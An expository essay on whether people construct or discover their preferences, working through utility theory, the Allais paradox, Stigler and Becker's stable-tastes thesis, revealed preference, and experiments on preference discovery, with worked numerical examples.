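# Do agents construct or discover their utility functions?

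## What a utility function is, and what it would mean to construct or discover one

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and which risks they will take. Decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, use them to work out what an agent with certain beliefs and preferences ought to do. Both usually start from preferences the agent already has. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and biologists disagree about where those preferences came from.

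A small example illustrates the disagreement. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) report in *Preference Discovery* that one of them had never eaten celeriac, a root vegetable, until a few years earlier. She expected to dislike it but liked it when she tried it. The three researchers take her to have had a taste for celeriac before the first bite and to have been wrong about it. But the story fits just as well if she had no attitude to the flavour until she ate it, and tasting it produced the liking, perhaps helped by how it was cooked and who she ate it with. A third possibility is that she was born liking sweet, nutty flavours, her likings never changed, and she lacked only the information that celeriac has such a flavour.

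These readings differ in what they imply would have happened if she had first encountered celeriac in another way. If she already had the taste, any fair trial of celeriac should have revealed the same one. If the tasting produced it, a first helping on a bad day might have left her with a lasting dislike that was just as genuine. And if she only lacked a fact, a good enough description of the flavour would have had the same effect as tasting it. She can taste celeriac for the first time only once, so nobody can compare these outcomes in her case.

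### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and ranks one thing against another. "I would rather have celeriac than turnip" is a preference. "Celeriac is nutritious" is not, because it isn't subjective, and strictly speaking neither is "I like celeriac", because it isn't comparative.

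Theorists usually require an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, a utility function exists. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* shows why with an example. Jill lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. These numbers are her utilities. They show where each option ranks and are not something Jill wants more of.

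Both conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a small fee each time she swaps one option for another she prefers. After three swaps she has the option she started with and has lost the fees.

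However, Jill's numbers can't guide decisions under risk. For example, one coin toss might be between options numbered 2 and 4, and another between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. If we renumber the 5 as 10, the ranking of the options stays the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better. To compare gambles, we need numbers that also represent the distances between options.

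### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get such numbers in 1944, building on an idea Frank Ramsey had in 1926. They considered preferences over lotteries as well as sure things, and added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery between B and some third option is at least as good as a lottery between A and that same option with the same odds.

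The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by its probability: EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The proof also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose the celeriac eater, now converted, ranks risotto first, celeriac soup second and boiled turnip last. We set the utility of risotto at 1 and of turnip at 0, then offer her a choice between the soup for certain and a lottery between risotto and turnip. She takes the lottery if the chance of risotto is 95%, and the soup if it is 30%. At some probability in between, she has no preference. Suppose it is 70%. The soup must then have the same utility as that lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

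The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With A at 10 and C at 2, the soup comes out at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and every new number is eight times the old one plus two. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Only the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely. On any permitted scale the soup sits seven tenths of the way from turnip to risotto, and that is a fact about her preferences. The method cannot measure absolute levels of utility. Two people may give identical answers even if one loves risotto and the other finds it merely the least bad option.

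The procedure does not depend on how she came by her ranking. She might have inherited it, picked it up from her parents or made it up when someone asked. If her answers meet the four conditions, she has a utility function, and it is the same function in each case. (The function represents one ranking at one time; whether a rational agent has to keep it is a separate dispute.) In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) count this disregard for the origin of preferences as a shortcoming of rational choice theory as a whole, which in their words treats preferences as "an essential but inexplicable feature of the agent's personal identity".

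Anyone who carries out this measurement "constructs" a utility function in the uncontroversial sense that a surveyor constructs a map. The dispute is about whether the agent's preferences existed before the measurement or the agent constructed them during it.

The theorem also applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, and real people's preferences often don't. The French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. In one version there are 100 tickets, and the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people then choose the $2,500 tickets. The second pair is the first pair with a $2,400 prize removed from the same 66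 tickets on both sides, so independence requires the two choices to match. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money fits both choices. A person who chooses this way has no von Neumann–Morgenstern function over money to discover, and to have one she would need to change some of her preferences.

### Learning about the world and learning about one's own tastes

The standard theory does allow some preferences to change. Dietrich and List explain how by distinguishing fundamental preferences, which are over fully specified outcomes, from derived preferences, which are over actions and depend on beliefs about what those actions lead to. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well stop if she comes to think it does not, even though her fundamental preference for healthy teeth has not changed.

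The same analysis applies to celeriac. Suppose she assigns a utility of 0.1 to a bitter, earthy flavour and 0.7 to a sweet, nutty one. Before the tasting, she thought there was an 80% chance that celeriac was bitter and earthy and a 20% chance that it was sweet and nutty. Ordering it was then worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 to her, so it made sense to choose a dinner worth 0.4 instead. After one mouthful, she is certain that it is sweet and nutty, and the value of ordering it rises to 0.7. She would now choose celeriac over the other dinner, although the utilities she assigns to the flavours haven't changed.

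Suppose instead that she knew precisely what celeriac tasted like from a friend's excellent description, and valued that flavour at 0.22 until she ate it and at 0.7 afterwards. In this version her fundamental preference changed, but her restaurant orders would be the same as in the previous version, so we could not tell the two versions apart from a record of her orders.

Delaney and colleagues separate learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes, and they study only the latter. Their agent knows every objective feature of every good but still does not know what she likes. This distinction is clear enough in a model, but outside one it depends on how outcomes are described. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that the description include everything that matters to the agent. For example, people prefer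 coffee to beer at seven in the morning with their cereal, not in general. If the outcome is "soup that she enjoys", then the agent preferred it to turnip all along and only learned about her own palate by tasting it, but if the outcome is "soup with this flavour", she may have acquired a new preference.

Always choosing the finer description doesn't settle the matter, because any change of taste could then be explained away. In a similar example from the same chapter, a man's circular preferences among x, y and z can be made to look transitive by treating "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different outcomes. To block this move, the chapter draws on the philosopher John Broome's proposal to count outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. That requires a view about which preferences are rational, which the formal theory does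 not supply.

Expecting to learn about one's own tastes can affect one's choices. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models an agent who is uncertain of her tastes and will choose again later. She sometimes picks the less attractive item now because trying it will help her choose better later. A rich enough set of her preferences over pairs of a lottery and a later menu is sufficient to identify what she is unsure of and how she learns. Even so, Cooke describes the agent only "as if" she learns an object's utility by consuming it. A person who expected consuming an object to create her taste for it would have a similar reason to experiment.

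### Whether there is anything to discover

An agent can discover its utility only if that utility can exist before the agent knows of it. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reports that the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson distinguish three notions of utility that bear on this. Representational utility, the standard notion in economics, is a device for describing behaviour and has no existence of its own. Substantive utility also describes behaviour, but it is a measurable quantity of neural activity that drives choice. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that is also felt as pleasure.

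The hedonic notion is the oldest. Economists once held that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough. Economists then treated preference as basic and utility as a way to represent it with numbers. If that is all utility is, the celeriac eater literally discovered nothing, and the numbers that describe her choices just changed after the tasting.

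A defender of the representational view could reply that preferences describe what an agent would choose as well as what she does choose, so it was true all along that she would choose celeriac once she had tasted it. I think this is the view's best reply, but it lets her "discover" her preference only in a weak sense.

"She would choose it after tasting" is true whether tasting reveals a liking she already had or creates one. Similarly, dry wood would burn if someone lit it, even though there is no fire in it yet.

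Relying on actual choices alone is worse, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb when he could have eloped with Juliet. He does so because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping. Someone who refuses celeriac also acts on both a belief and a preference, and we can't separate the two from the refusal alone.

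The substantive notion needs evidence from inside the agent. Some comes from a 2014 experiment on two monkeys by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz, which Robson and Robalino rely on. The experimenters offered each monkey a sure amount of juice or a 50–50 gamble between two amounts, found the points of indifference, and drew a utility curve from them, much as in the soup example. The curve also predicted choices in gambles they had not used to draw it. The experimenters then gave the monkeys unexpected juice in varying amounts and recorded the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. The firing rates followed roughly the same curve.

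This is good evidence that something in a monkey's brain tracks the utility implied by its choices. It is weaker evidence that the firing causes the choices, since neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or reflects wanting. The evidence about pleasure is weaker still, and Robson and Robalino call their own account tentative. One study they cite found that eating released the brain's natural opioids, which researchers associate with pleasure, whether or not the meal tasted good.

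Firmly establishing a substantive utility would still not settle the celeriac case. Her brain would contain a quantity she could discover, but that quantity might have taken its present value at the first bite.

### Three umpires

The psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler use an old baseball joke to illustrate the options, which Slovic quotes in full in *The Construction of Preference*. Three umpires explain how they call pitches. One calls them as he sees them. For Tversky and Thaler, he stands for the view that values exist in the way body temperature does, and that people report them as best they can, with some error. Another calls them as they are, and he stands for the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He stands for the view that people commonly construct their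 values during elicitation, meaning whatever procedure gets them to express a preference.

Delaney and colleagues evidently think people have preferences but can misjudge them, as an umpire can misjudge a pitch. Someone who thinks the celeriac eater always knew which flavours she liked, and lacked only a fact about a vegetable, is closer to the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. Tversky and Thaler thought the research they reviewed best fitted the last umpire's view, that preferences are often constructed when people are asked for them. Slovic agrees, largely because people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected.

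The joke concerns how a person's report relates to her values when she makes it, so it leaves out someone who sets out to acquire a taste, as well as what evolution contributed before anyone reported a preference. It also suggests that one umpire must be right about every preference, which seems unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes several kinds of gap in a person's ranking. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which she can reach by observation or reflection, and "discover" is the natural word for these. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing about her as she is now determines which she will reach. Still others have none. For example, she may never be able to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The same person could have gaps of every kind, so we could learn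 little about her other preferences from her feelings about celeriac.

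## The view that preferences are fixed inputs

Most economic models predict an agent's choices from her preferences. Dietrich and List (2011) point out that in the standard versions, a rational agent never changes her fundamental preferences, and only her derived preferences change as she learns new facts.

People defend this starting point for different reasons. The philosopher David Hume argued that reason cannot supply anyone's ultimate ends. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted to study choices without guessing at what lies behind them. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists would explain more if they treated tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and this is the only one of the three positions that implies tastes stay the same.

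### Hume on ends

Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is the slave of the passions. People learn by reasoning what is true and what leads to what, but a fact moves someone to act only if it bears on something she already cares about. Hume would call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person picks means that won't achieve her end. Both are faults in derived preferences. Fundamental preferences can't be unreasonable in either way, and in Hume's example it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

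If Hume is right, argument alone cannot give anyone a new ultimate end, though philosophers who think people can reason their way to a new outlook disagree. A person's ends could still change in other ways. Hume himself thought that custom and repetition could turn pain into pleasure, so his view allows for someone who likes celeriac more each time she eats it.

Many economists came to take tastes as given rather than try to explain them. Stigler and Becker describe the traditional view, which treats a man's desires as data. On this view, the state can lock up an arsonist, but nobody can persuade him not to want fires. Milton Friedman, whom Jacobs (2016) quotes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, had a more modest reason. He thought economists had little to say about how wants form, so they should trace the consequences of given wants and leave their formation to psychologists.

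Stigler and Becker disliked explaining differences in behaviour by differences in taste, because an economist who does so has nothing further to look for. They preferred to read the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes as meaning that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who accepts this has to keep searching for differences in prices and incomes to explain the behaviour.

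### Music and consumption capital

Tastes seem to change all the time, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Stigler and Becker tested it on an example from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become.

Stigler and Becker begin by defining utility over the things a household makes from goods with its own time and skill, rather than over the goods themselves. For example, a listener wants music appreciation, M, and other such things, Z, so her utility function is U(M, Z). She produces appreciation from listening time and a stock of skill, and the more skill she has, the more appreciation she gets from each hour. The skill comes partly from education and partly from her earlier listening. Stigler and Becker call such a stock "consumption capital".

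Nobody sells appreciation, so it has no market price. It does have a shadow price, meaning what one more unit costs her to produce:

π = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation she gets from an extra hour, and A is the value of the time that her added skill will save her later. As she gains skill, MP rises and w/MP falls. But A shrinks as she ages, because she has fewer years left to use the skill, and that raises the price. Stigler and Becker expect the gain in skill to matter more, at least while she is young. Appreciation then gets cheaper with exposure, so she consumes more of it, as she would of anything else that got cheaper.

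A small example shows how this works. Suppose she has twelve free hours a week and her utility is √M + √Z. An hour spent on other things always yields one unit of Z. At first, an hour of listening also yields one unit of M, and she does best by spending six hours on each. A few years later an hour of listening yields two units. If she stayed at six hours, her utility would be √12 + √6, or about 5.9. Eight hours give her √16 + √4 = 6, which is the most she can get. When an hour yields three units, her best choice is nine hours. She now listens half as much again as she did at the start, and her utility function has been √M + √Z throughout. (The example leaves out A, so she never listens as an investment in future skill. Including it would add to her hours early on.)

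Her listening hours rose only because she responds strongly to the price of appreciation. When the time needed for a unit of appreciation halved, she went from six units to sixteen. Had she gone only to ten, she would have enjoyed music more but listened for five hours a week instead of six. So Stigler and Becker conclude that listening time is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that consumption changes by a larger proportion than the price does.

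### Heroin and inelastic demand

For heroin, they reverse the effect of past use. The user takes heroin to produce euphoria, but each use lowers the "euphoric capital" that makes later doses work. Euphoria therefore becomes more expensive with exposure, and she gets less of it. Her heroin use can still rise if her demand for euphoria is inelastic enough.

Suppose a user has twelve units of income and a utility function of −1/E − 1/Z, where E is euphoria. (The values are negative, but only comparisons between them matter.) At first, a unit of income spent on heroin gives her one unit of euphoria, and she spends six. Later it gives her only a quarter of a unit. She then does best to spend eight, which gives her two units of euphoria. The price of euphoria has quadrupled but she still consumes a third as much of it as before, so she spends more on heroin. If she had the music lover's utility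 function instead, with euphoria in place of appreciation, the same loss of capital would have cut her spending from six to 2.4.

Stigler and Becker argue that heroin use grows with exposure because demand was already inelastic, reversing the usual view that users ignore the price because they are addicted. They infer that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or jailing its dealers, will mostly make addicts poorer and reduce their use only a little. They also infer that someone who foresaw the consequences might never start, and that someone who foresaw them and used heroin anyway would be worse off if others stopped her.

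I would not put much weight on that last inference, because it assumes fixed tastes as well as accurate foresight. If heroin changes what the user wants by acting on the parts of the brain that handle reward, her willingness to start is little evidence of what she will want later. Stigler and Becker show that rising use is compatible with constant tastes, but not that tastes stay constant when a drug alters the brain.

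### When a fixed utility function can be wrong

Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their thesis directly and that it still can't explain plenty of behaviour. They ask economists to choose between the two views of taste by their "comparative analytical productivities", meaning which view yields more useful results. They can apply the same method well beyond addiction, which supports their case. For example, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create wants. Stigler and Becker answer that an advertisement for jewellery can instead persuade a buyer, rightly or wrongly, that each piece brings her more prestige. She then believes she can get the same prestige for less money, so she buys more jewellery even though her taste for prestige hasn't changed.

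But an economist can do this with any change in preferences. Suppose someone's utility function over goods is u₁ this year and u₂ next year. Define a function U(x, s) that equals u₁(x) when s is 1 and u₂(x) when s is 2. U stays the same while s changes. Jacobs concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. If no observable variable can serve as s, an economist can assume an unobservable one. Jacobs's main example is the human capital in Stigler and Becker's own models.

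The music example has this weakness. With S units of appreciation per hour and t hours of listening, √M is √(St), which equals √S × √t. Economists could read √S either as the listener's skill or as the strength of her taste for listening, which has grown from 1 to about 1.4 and then to about 1.7. Both readings predict six, eight and nine hours, so we could not tell from any record of her hours which is right.

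A separate measure of skill could test the skill account, such as whether a listener recognises a melody when it returns in another key. If her listening hours kept rising but her scores did not, that would be evidence against the account. Stigler and Becker also use consumption capital to predict that older people will change less than the young when their surroundings change permanently, because they have fewer years left to make learning new ways worthwhile. They add that economists can estimate the elasticity of demand independently, from changes in input prices, and then check whether it is high for beneficial addictions and low for harmful ones.

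Their explanation of habit is even easier to test. A shopper may keep going back to the same shop because looking for a better price takes time, worth C to her, even if her habit looks like a taste for that shop or an attachment to custom. Suppose the item costs p, and after each purchase the price she pays drifts up by a fraction δ compared with what a new search would find. She should then search again after roughly √(2C/δp) purchases. If a search costs her $5, the item costs $10 and the drift is 1%, she should search after every ten purchases. An economist can measure C, p and δ without looking at how often she searches, so the explanation would fail if she went back a hundred times while the price climbed.

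A redescription is testable when we can measure the added variable separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, or when a rule fixed in advance limits how that variable can change. Otherwise, we can choose whatever value fits, and the redescription only relabels the behaviour.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) sets out three models, each of which accommodates more behaviour than the last and so rules out less. In classical conditioning, every change of preference comes from new information, and the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. Jeffrey conditioning also allows her prior beliefs to change, and generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change too.

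Under classical conditioning, an agent who is only going to learn facts cannot expect her valuation of an option to rise on average. The celeriac eater's valuation of 0.22 before the tasting was already the weighted average of the 0.7 and 0.1 she might arrive at afterwards. Suppose instead that she valued the dish at 0.22 but was certain she would value it at 0.7 after ten helpings. Information alone could not explain the expected rise, because a fact she was certain of would already have raised her valuation. An economist could still keep her utility function fixed by supposing that ten helpings build up a stock of celeriac-tasting capital, but that capital would need independent evidence, just as musical skill does. Bradley similarly objects that hidden changes of belief may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

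Explaining behaviour by changes in taste is no less open to abuse. In 1973 Becker and Robert Michael objected that, without a theory of how preferences form, an economist could explain any observation by saying that tastes had changed. *Prices versus preferences*, a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, partly supports their objection. It shows that, under mild conditions, letting the taste for a single good vary is enough to reconcile a consumer's purchases with utility maximisation. The researchers therefore calculate the smallest change in tastes needed, and use this method to examine how far prices, rather than tastes, explain changes in tobacco consumption. This seems more promising than ruling out taste change from the start, although their "taste" could include anything other than price that affects smoking, such as news about lung cancer.

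### Revealed preference and its critics

Samuelson had another reason for not asking where preferences come from. In 1938 economists widely regarded utility as unmeasurable, and he wanted to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts how others completed the programme. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added the restrictions that Samuelson's version lacked, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

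If preferences are fixed, some combinations of choices are ruled out. Suppose that in January coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four coffees and two teas. She could have bought two coffees and four teas for $8, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first bundle. In February the prices swap, and she spends $10 on two coffees and four teas, although the January bundle would have cost $8. No single utility function fits both months if it gives weight to saving money or to having more of either drink.

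She may have chosen inconsistently, or she may have stopped liking coffee. Jacobs stresses that researchers can test rationality and stability only together, because testing either requires assuming the other. Studies of purchases over long periods have rarely found violations like hers. But incomes mostly rose over those periods, so people kept buying bundles they could not have afforded earlier, and their choices seldom had a chance to conflict with previous ones. Laboratory experiments that avoid this problem have found substantial rates of violation.

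Economists can build utility functions from choices, and even refuse all other evidence, while believing that preferences are states of mind. Philosophers mostly argue about the stronger claim that preferences in economics are nothing more than patterns in choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in accepting this claim, whereas Beck thinks it still has considerable influence among them.

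The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects the view that preferences are simply choices. He defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's ranking of the options after considering everything that matters to her. Her choices also depend on her beliefs. Romeo, for example, killed himself because he believed Juliet was dead. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, and anyone who inferred that Sam prefers wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. Critics also object that economists use preferences to explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing.

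The economist Amartya Sen objects that people's choices also reflect social norms. Someone may never take the biggest slice of cake and yet be delighted when another person makes her take it. A man may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but refuse if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about his host from the longer menu. Sen doubts that a single ranking can represent self-interest, well-being and norms at once. A theorist who infers such a ranking from choices anyway will count whatever a person does as maximising her own utility.

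Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of the argument from belief. She accepts that economists have to describe the options as the agent sees them, so Sam chose what she took to be avocado. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism and thinks that preferences among options described in this way can still be patterns in choice. According to Beck, Thoma's rule is that a feature belongs in the description if the agent would choose differently depending on whether she believes it is present. One of Thoma's examples is a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. Her choices are consistent if the options are "coffee with a meeting ahead", "coffee with no meeting" and so on. Thoma doubts that the woman ever ranks such options in her head, because on an ordinary morning she just thinks about the taste.

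Beck replies that a meeting changes her choice because she cares about staying calm. An economist who finds out which features make a difference has therefore found out what motivates her, under another name. She adds that a preference could be whatever mechanism makes her choose coffee on some days and tea on others, and need not be a conscious ranking. Economists who saw her only on ordinary days could fit her choices perfectly with "always prefers coffee" and still be wrong about the mechanism.

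A defender of the behavioural view can again appeal to what the coffee drinker would choose, which makes "always prefers coffee" wrong about the pattern too. But then something about her on an ordinary morning must make it true that she would choose tea before a meeting, and it is hard to see what that could be other than the sort of mechanism Beck describes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, instead answers the complaint about explanation by arguing that an explanation can work by unifying many choices, without citing their causes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, side with the critics and compare preferences to electrons, which nobody sees but physicists take to be real.

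The two sides would describe discovery and construction differently. If preferences are patterns in choice, the celeriac eater discovers hers much as an onlooker would, by noticing what she chooses, and almost nothing counts as construction. Slovic's subjects chose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. But they could perceive that they were being asked for a price, and this changed their answer, so by Thoma's rule it would be part of the description of the options. The subjects would then have one stable set of preferences for choosing and another for pricing.

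If preferences are evaluations in the mind, as Hausman holds, we can ask whether a subject had ranked the two gambles before anyone asked her about them. If she had, she could discover the ranking or misreport it; otherwise, she constructed it when she answered. Beck's mechanism allows for a case in between, because whatever turns questions into answers could have been in place for years before she had any view about those gambles.

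## The view that people discover their preferences through experience

Someone asked to compare two gambles may already have a ranking of them without having noticed it. The economist Charles Plott thought people are usually in this position. His discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is that each person has stable and coherent preferences but needs practice before their choices reflect them. *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano 2008) quotes Plott's view that people learn what they want "through a process of reflection and practice".

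Plott described this process in three stages. At first, someone new to a task chooses impulsively, and her choices look erratic or biased. If she repeats the task, has enough at stake to give it her attention, and sees the results of her choices, she settles into choices that reflect what she wants. In the third stage, she also takes into account that other people have been through the same process, which matters in a market or a vote, where her best choice depends on theirs.

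The hypothesis could reconcile utility theory with the Allais choices, which fit no utility function over money. If these choices are beginners' mistakes, the person who makes them may still have such a function, which she will act on after enough practice.

### Learning the rules and learning one's tastes

Practice can change people's choices without teaching them anything about their tastes. Suppose a newcomer to auctions bids for a mug that is worth $6 to her, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. She bids $4, hoping for a bargain, and loses to someone who bids $5. If she had bid $6, she would have paid $5 and come out $1 ahead. After a few rounds, she realizes that she can never do better than bidding what the mug is worth to her. She starts bidding $6, although she likes the mug no more than before.

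Braga and Starmer (2005) call this institutional learning, and they distinguish it from learning one's own values. The celeriac eater already knew how restaurants work, so anything she discovered about herself was a value. Plott's hypothesis covers both kinds of learning, which makes the evidence for it hard to interpret. For example, Delaney and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker, in which people made fewer Allais violations over repeated trials, but only if they got feedback. These people may have discovered how they feel about risk. They may also just have learned, by watching gambles play out, what a 33% chance means in practice.

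Other experiments have gone against Plott. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, point out that if people do have to discover which actions serve them best, ordinary experiments will mix up several effects. They recommend giving each subject only one distinct choice task for real stakes. The tests they review that did so found the same violations of independence as other studies. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Sugden adds that he and his colleagues often found violations persisting after repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in markets. (In some repeated markets, including Tufano's, bids drifted towards whatever price had come up before, which suggests that the market was shaping people's values.)

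Defenders of the hypothesis can explain any contrary result by saying that the subjects needed more practice, so no experiment can count against it unless they specify beforehand how much practice is enough. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), who call the evidence mixed, avoid this problem in *Revealing preference discovery* by defining discovery more narrowly. In their models, a person learns her definite preference between two things once she has chosen each of them at least once. Choosing risotto over celeriac before she has tried celeriac, and celeriac over risotto afterwards, is consistent with discovery, but continuing to switch between them after she has tried both is not. Economists can run this test on any dated record of choices.

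Sugden recounts a more general objection from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who complained that Plott treated rational choices as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain the deviations. Kahneman compared this with a theory of vision that explained illusions but took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the error is evidence of how they judge distance in general. If choice works in a similar way, the habits of mind behind a novice's odd choices may also shape an expert's settled ones. Stable choices would then be poor evidence that someone has discovered a preference they already had.

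### Why a rational taster may stop early

Choices can also become stable because a person has stopped trying new things. In a 2018 version of their paper, Delaney and colleagues modeled this with an agent called Alice, who is born with fixed tastes but doesn't know what they are. To make learning as easy for her as they could, they assumed that one proper taste of anything tells her exactly how much she likes it, and that she never forgets. Like Cooke's agent, she plans ahead and will sometimes try a thing she expects to dislike. She still won't learn all her tastes, because whenever she tries something new she gives up something she knows she likes.

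Suppose a diner's usual dish is worth 10 to her. She thinks there is a 10% chance that celeriac would be worth 14 and a 90% chance that it would be worth 2. Its expected value is 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.2, so by trying it tonight she would lose 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 on average. She would then know whether to order it again or go back to her usual dish, and if she liked it, she would gain 4 at every later dinner. With twelve dinners left after tonight, her expected gain is 12 × 0.1 × 4 = 4.8. This is less than 6.8, so she orders the usual. Tomorrow there will be only eleven later dinners, so the case for trying celeriac will be weaker.

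In fact, celeriac is worth 14 to her. Over the thirteen dinners she misses out on 13 × 4 = 52, although each decision was reasonable given what she believed.

She would have tried it if she had expected at least eighteen more dinners. But if she is impatient, even an unlimited number of dinners may not be enough. If she gives each dinner only 90% of the weight of the one before, all her future gains together are worth 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6, and she never tries it. She would be more willing to try it if she were less sure what to expect. If she thought celeriac had a 10% chance of being worth 23 and a 90% chance of being worth 1, the average would still be 3.2. But the possible gain at each of the twelve later dinners would now be 13, and her total expected gain from those dinners would be 12 × 0.1 × 13 = 15.6.

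These results depend on her having to order a whole dish. If a spoonful, a twentieth of a portion, were enough to tell her whether she liked it, she would expect to lose only 0.34 by trying it, and she would do so. The loss shrinks with the size of the taste she needs, and once it is small enough, a rational agent will sample everything that has any chance of being an improvement. Delaney and colleagues therefore assume that a person learns nothing from less than some minimum quantity. They contrast their model with earlier theories of learning by sampling, including Cooke's and that of Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016). In their view, each of these theories either guarantees full learning by letting people learn at effectively no loss, or does not focus on whether learning is ever complete.

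The assumption of a minimum taste seems right for a dinner, and it matters more for a house or a job, where the smallest useful trial may take months. Some trials that long may also change what the person wants, which is a separate issue. The assumption is less convincing where people can learn without consuming anything, for instance by vividly imagining the experience. Delaney and colleagues accept that learning this way would ease the problem.

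If this model is right, economists should not infer from years of steady choices that people know their own tastes. The diner above orders the same dish thirteen times in a row and is wrong the whole time about how much they like celeriac. The model also implies that people become too pessimistic about what they have not tried, because someone who overrates a dish will probably order it and be disappointed, but someone who underrates it may never find out.

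### An experiment with imaginary fruit

Delaney and colleagues tested these ideas in February 2018 with 646 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each round of a game, a subject spent a budget on bread and on fruits with made-up names. Everything cost 1 per unit. Bread was always available and always earned 65 points. Each of the ten fruits had a 25% or 50% chance of being available in any round. The software gave each fruit a true value between 50 and 80 points, which differed between subjects but stayed the same throughout the game. A thousand points were worth a dollar.

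At first, subjects saw only a "starting guess" for each fruit, which was its true value plus or minus a random error. When a subject bought a unit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. Suppose a fruit was worth 75 and the guess was 55. A subject who trusted the guess would buy bread instead and miss out on 10 points per unit. If the true value was 55 and the guess was 75, she would discover her mistake after buying one unit of the fruit. The researchers varied the budget (3 or 6 units a round), the length of the subject's "life" (10 or 20 rounds) and the largest possible error (25 or 49 points).

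By round 20, subjects had tried about 87% of the fruits on average, although 98.5% had been on sale at some point. Only 50.2% of the subjects with 20 rounds had tried every fruit by the end, and only 15.9% of those with 10. Of the subjects with the larger budget, 36.1% tried every fruit, compared with 27.0% of those with the smaller one. Subjects were less likely to have tried a fruit if it was rarely on sale, had a low starting guess or competed with more valuable fruits. In the 20-round game, 85.6% bought nothing new in the last three rounds. About half of these subjects had no fruits left to try by then, so at least 35% of those in the 20-round game had untried fruits and bought none of them.

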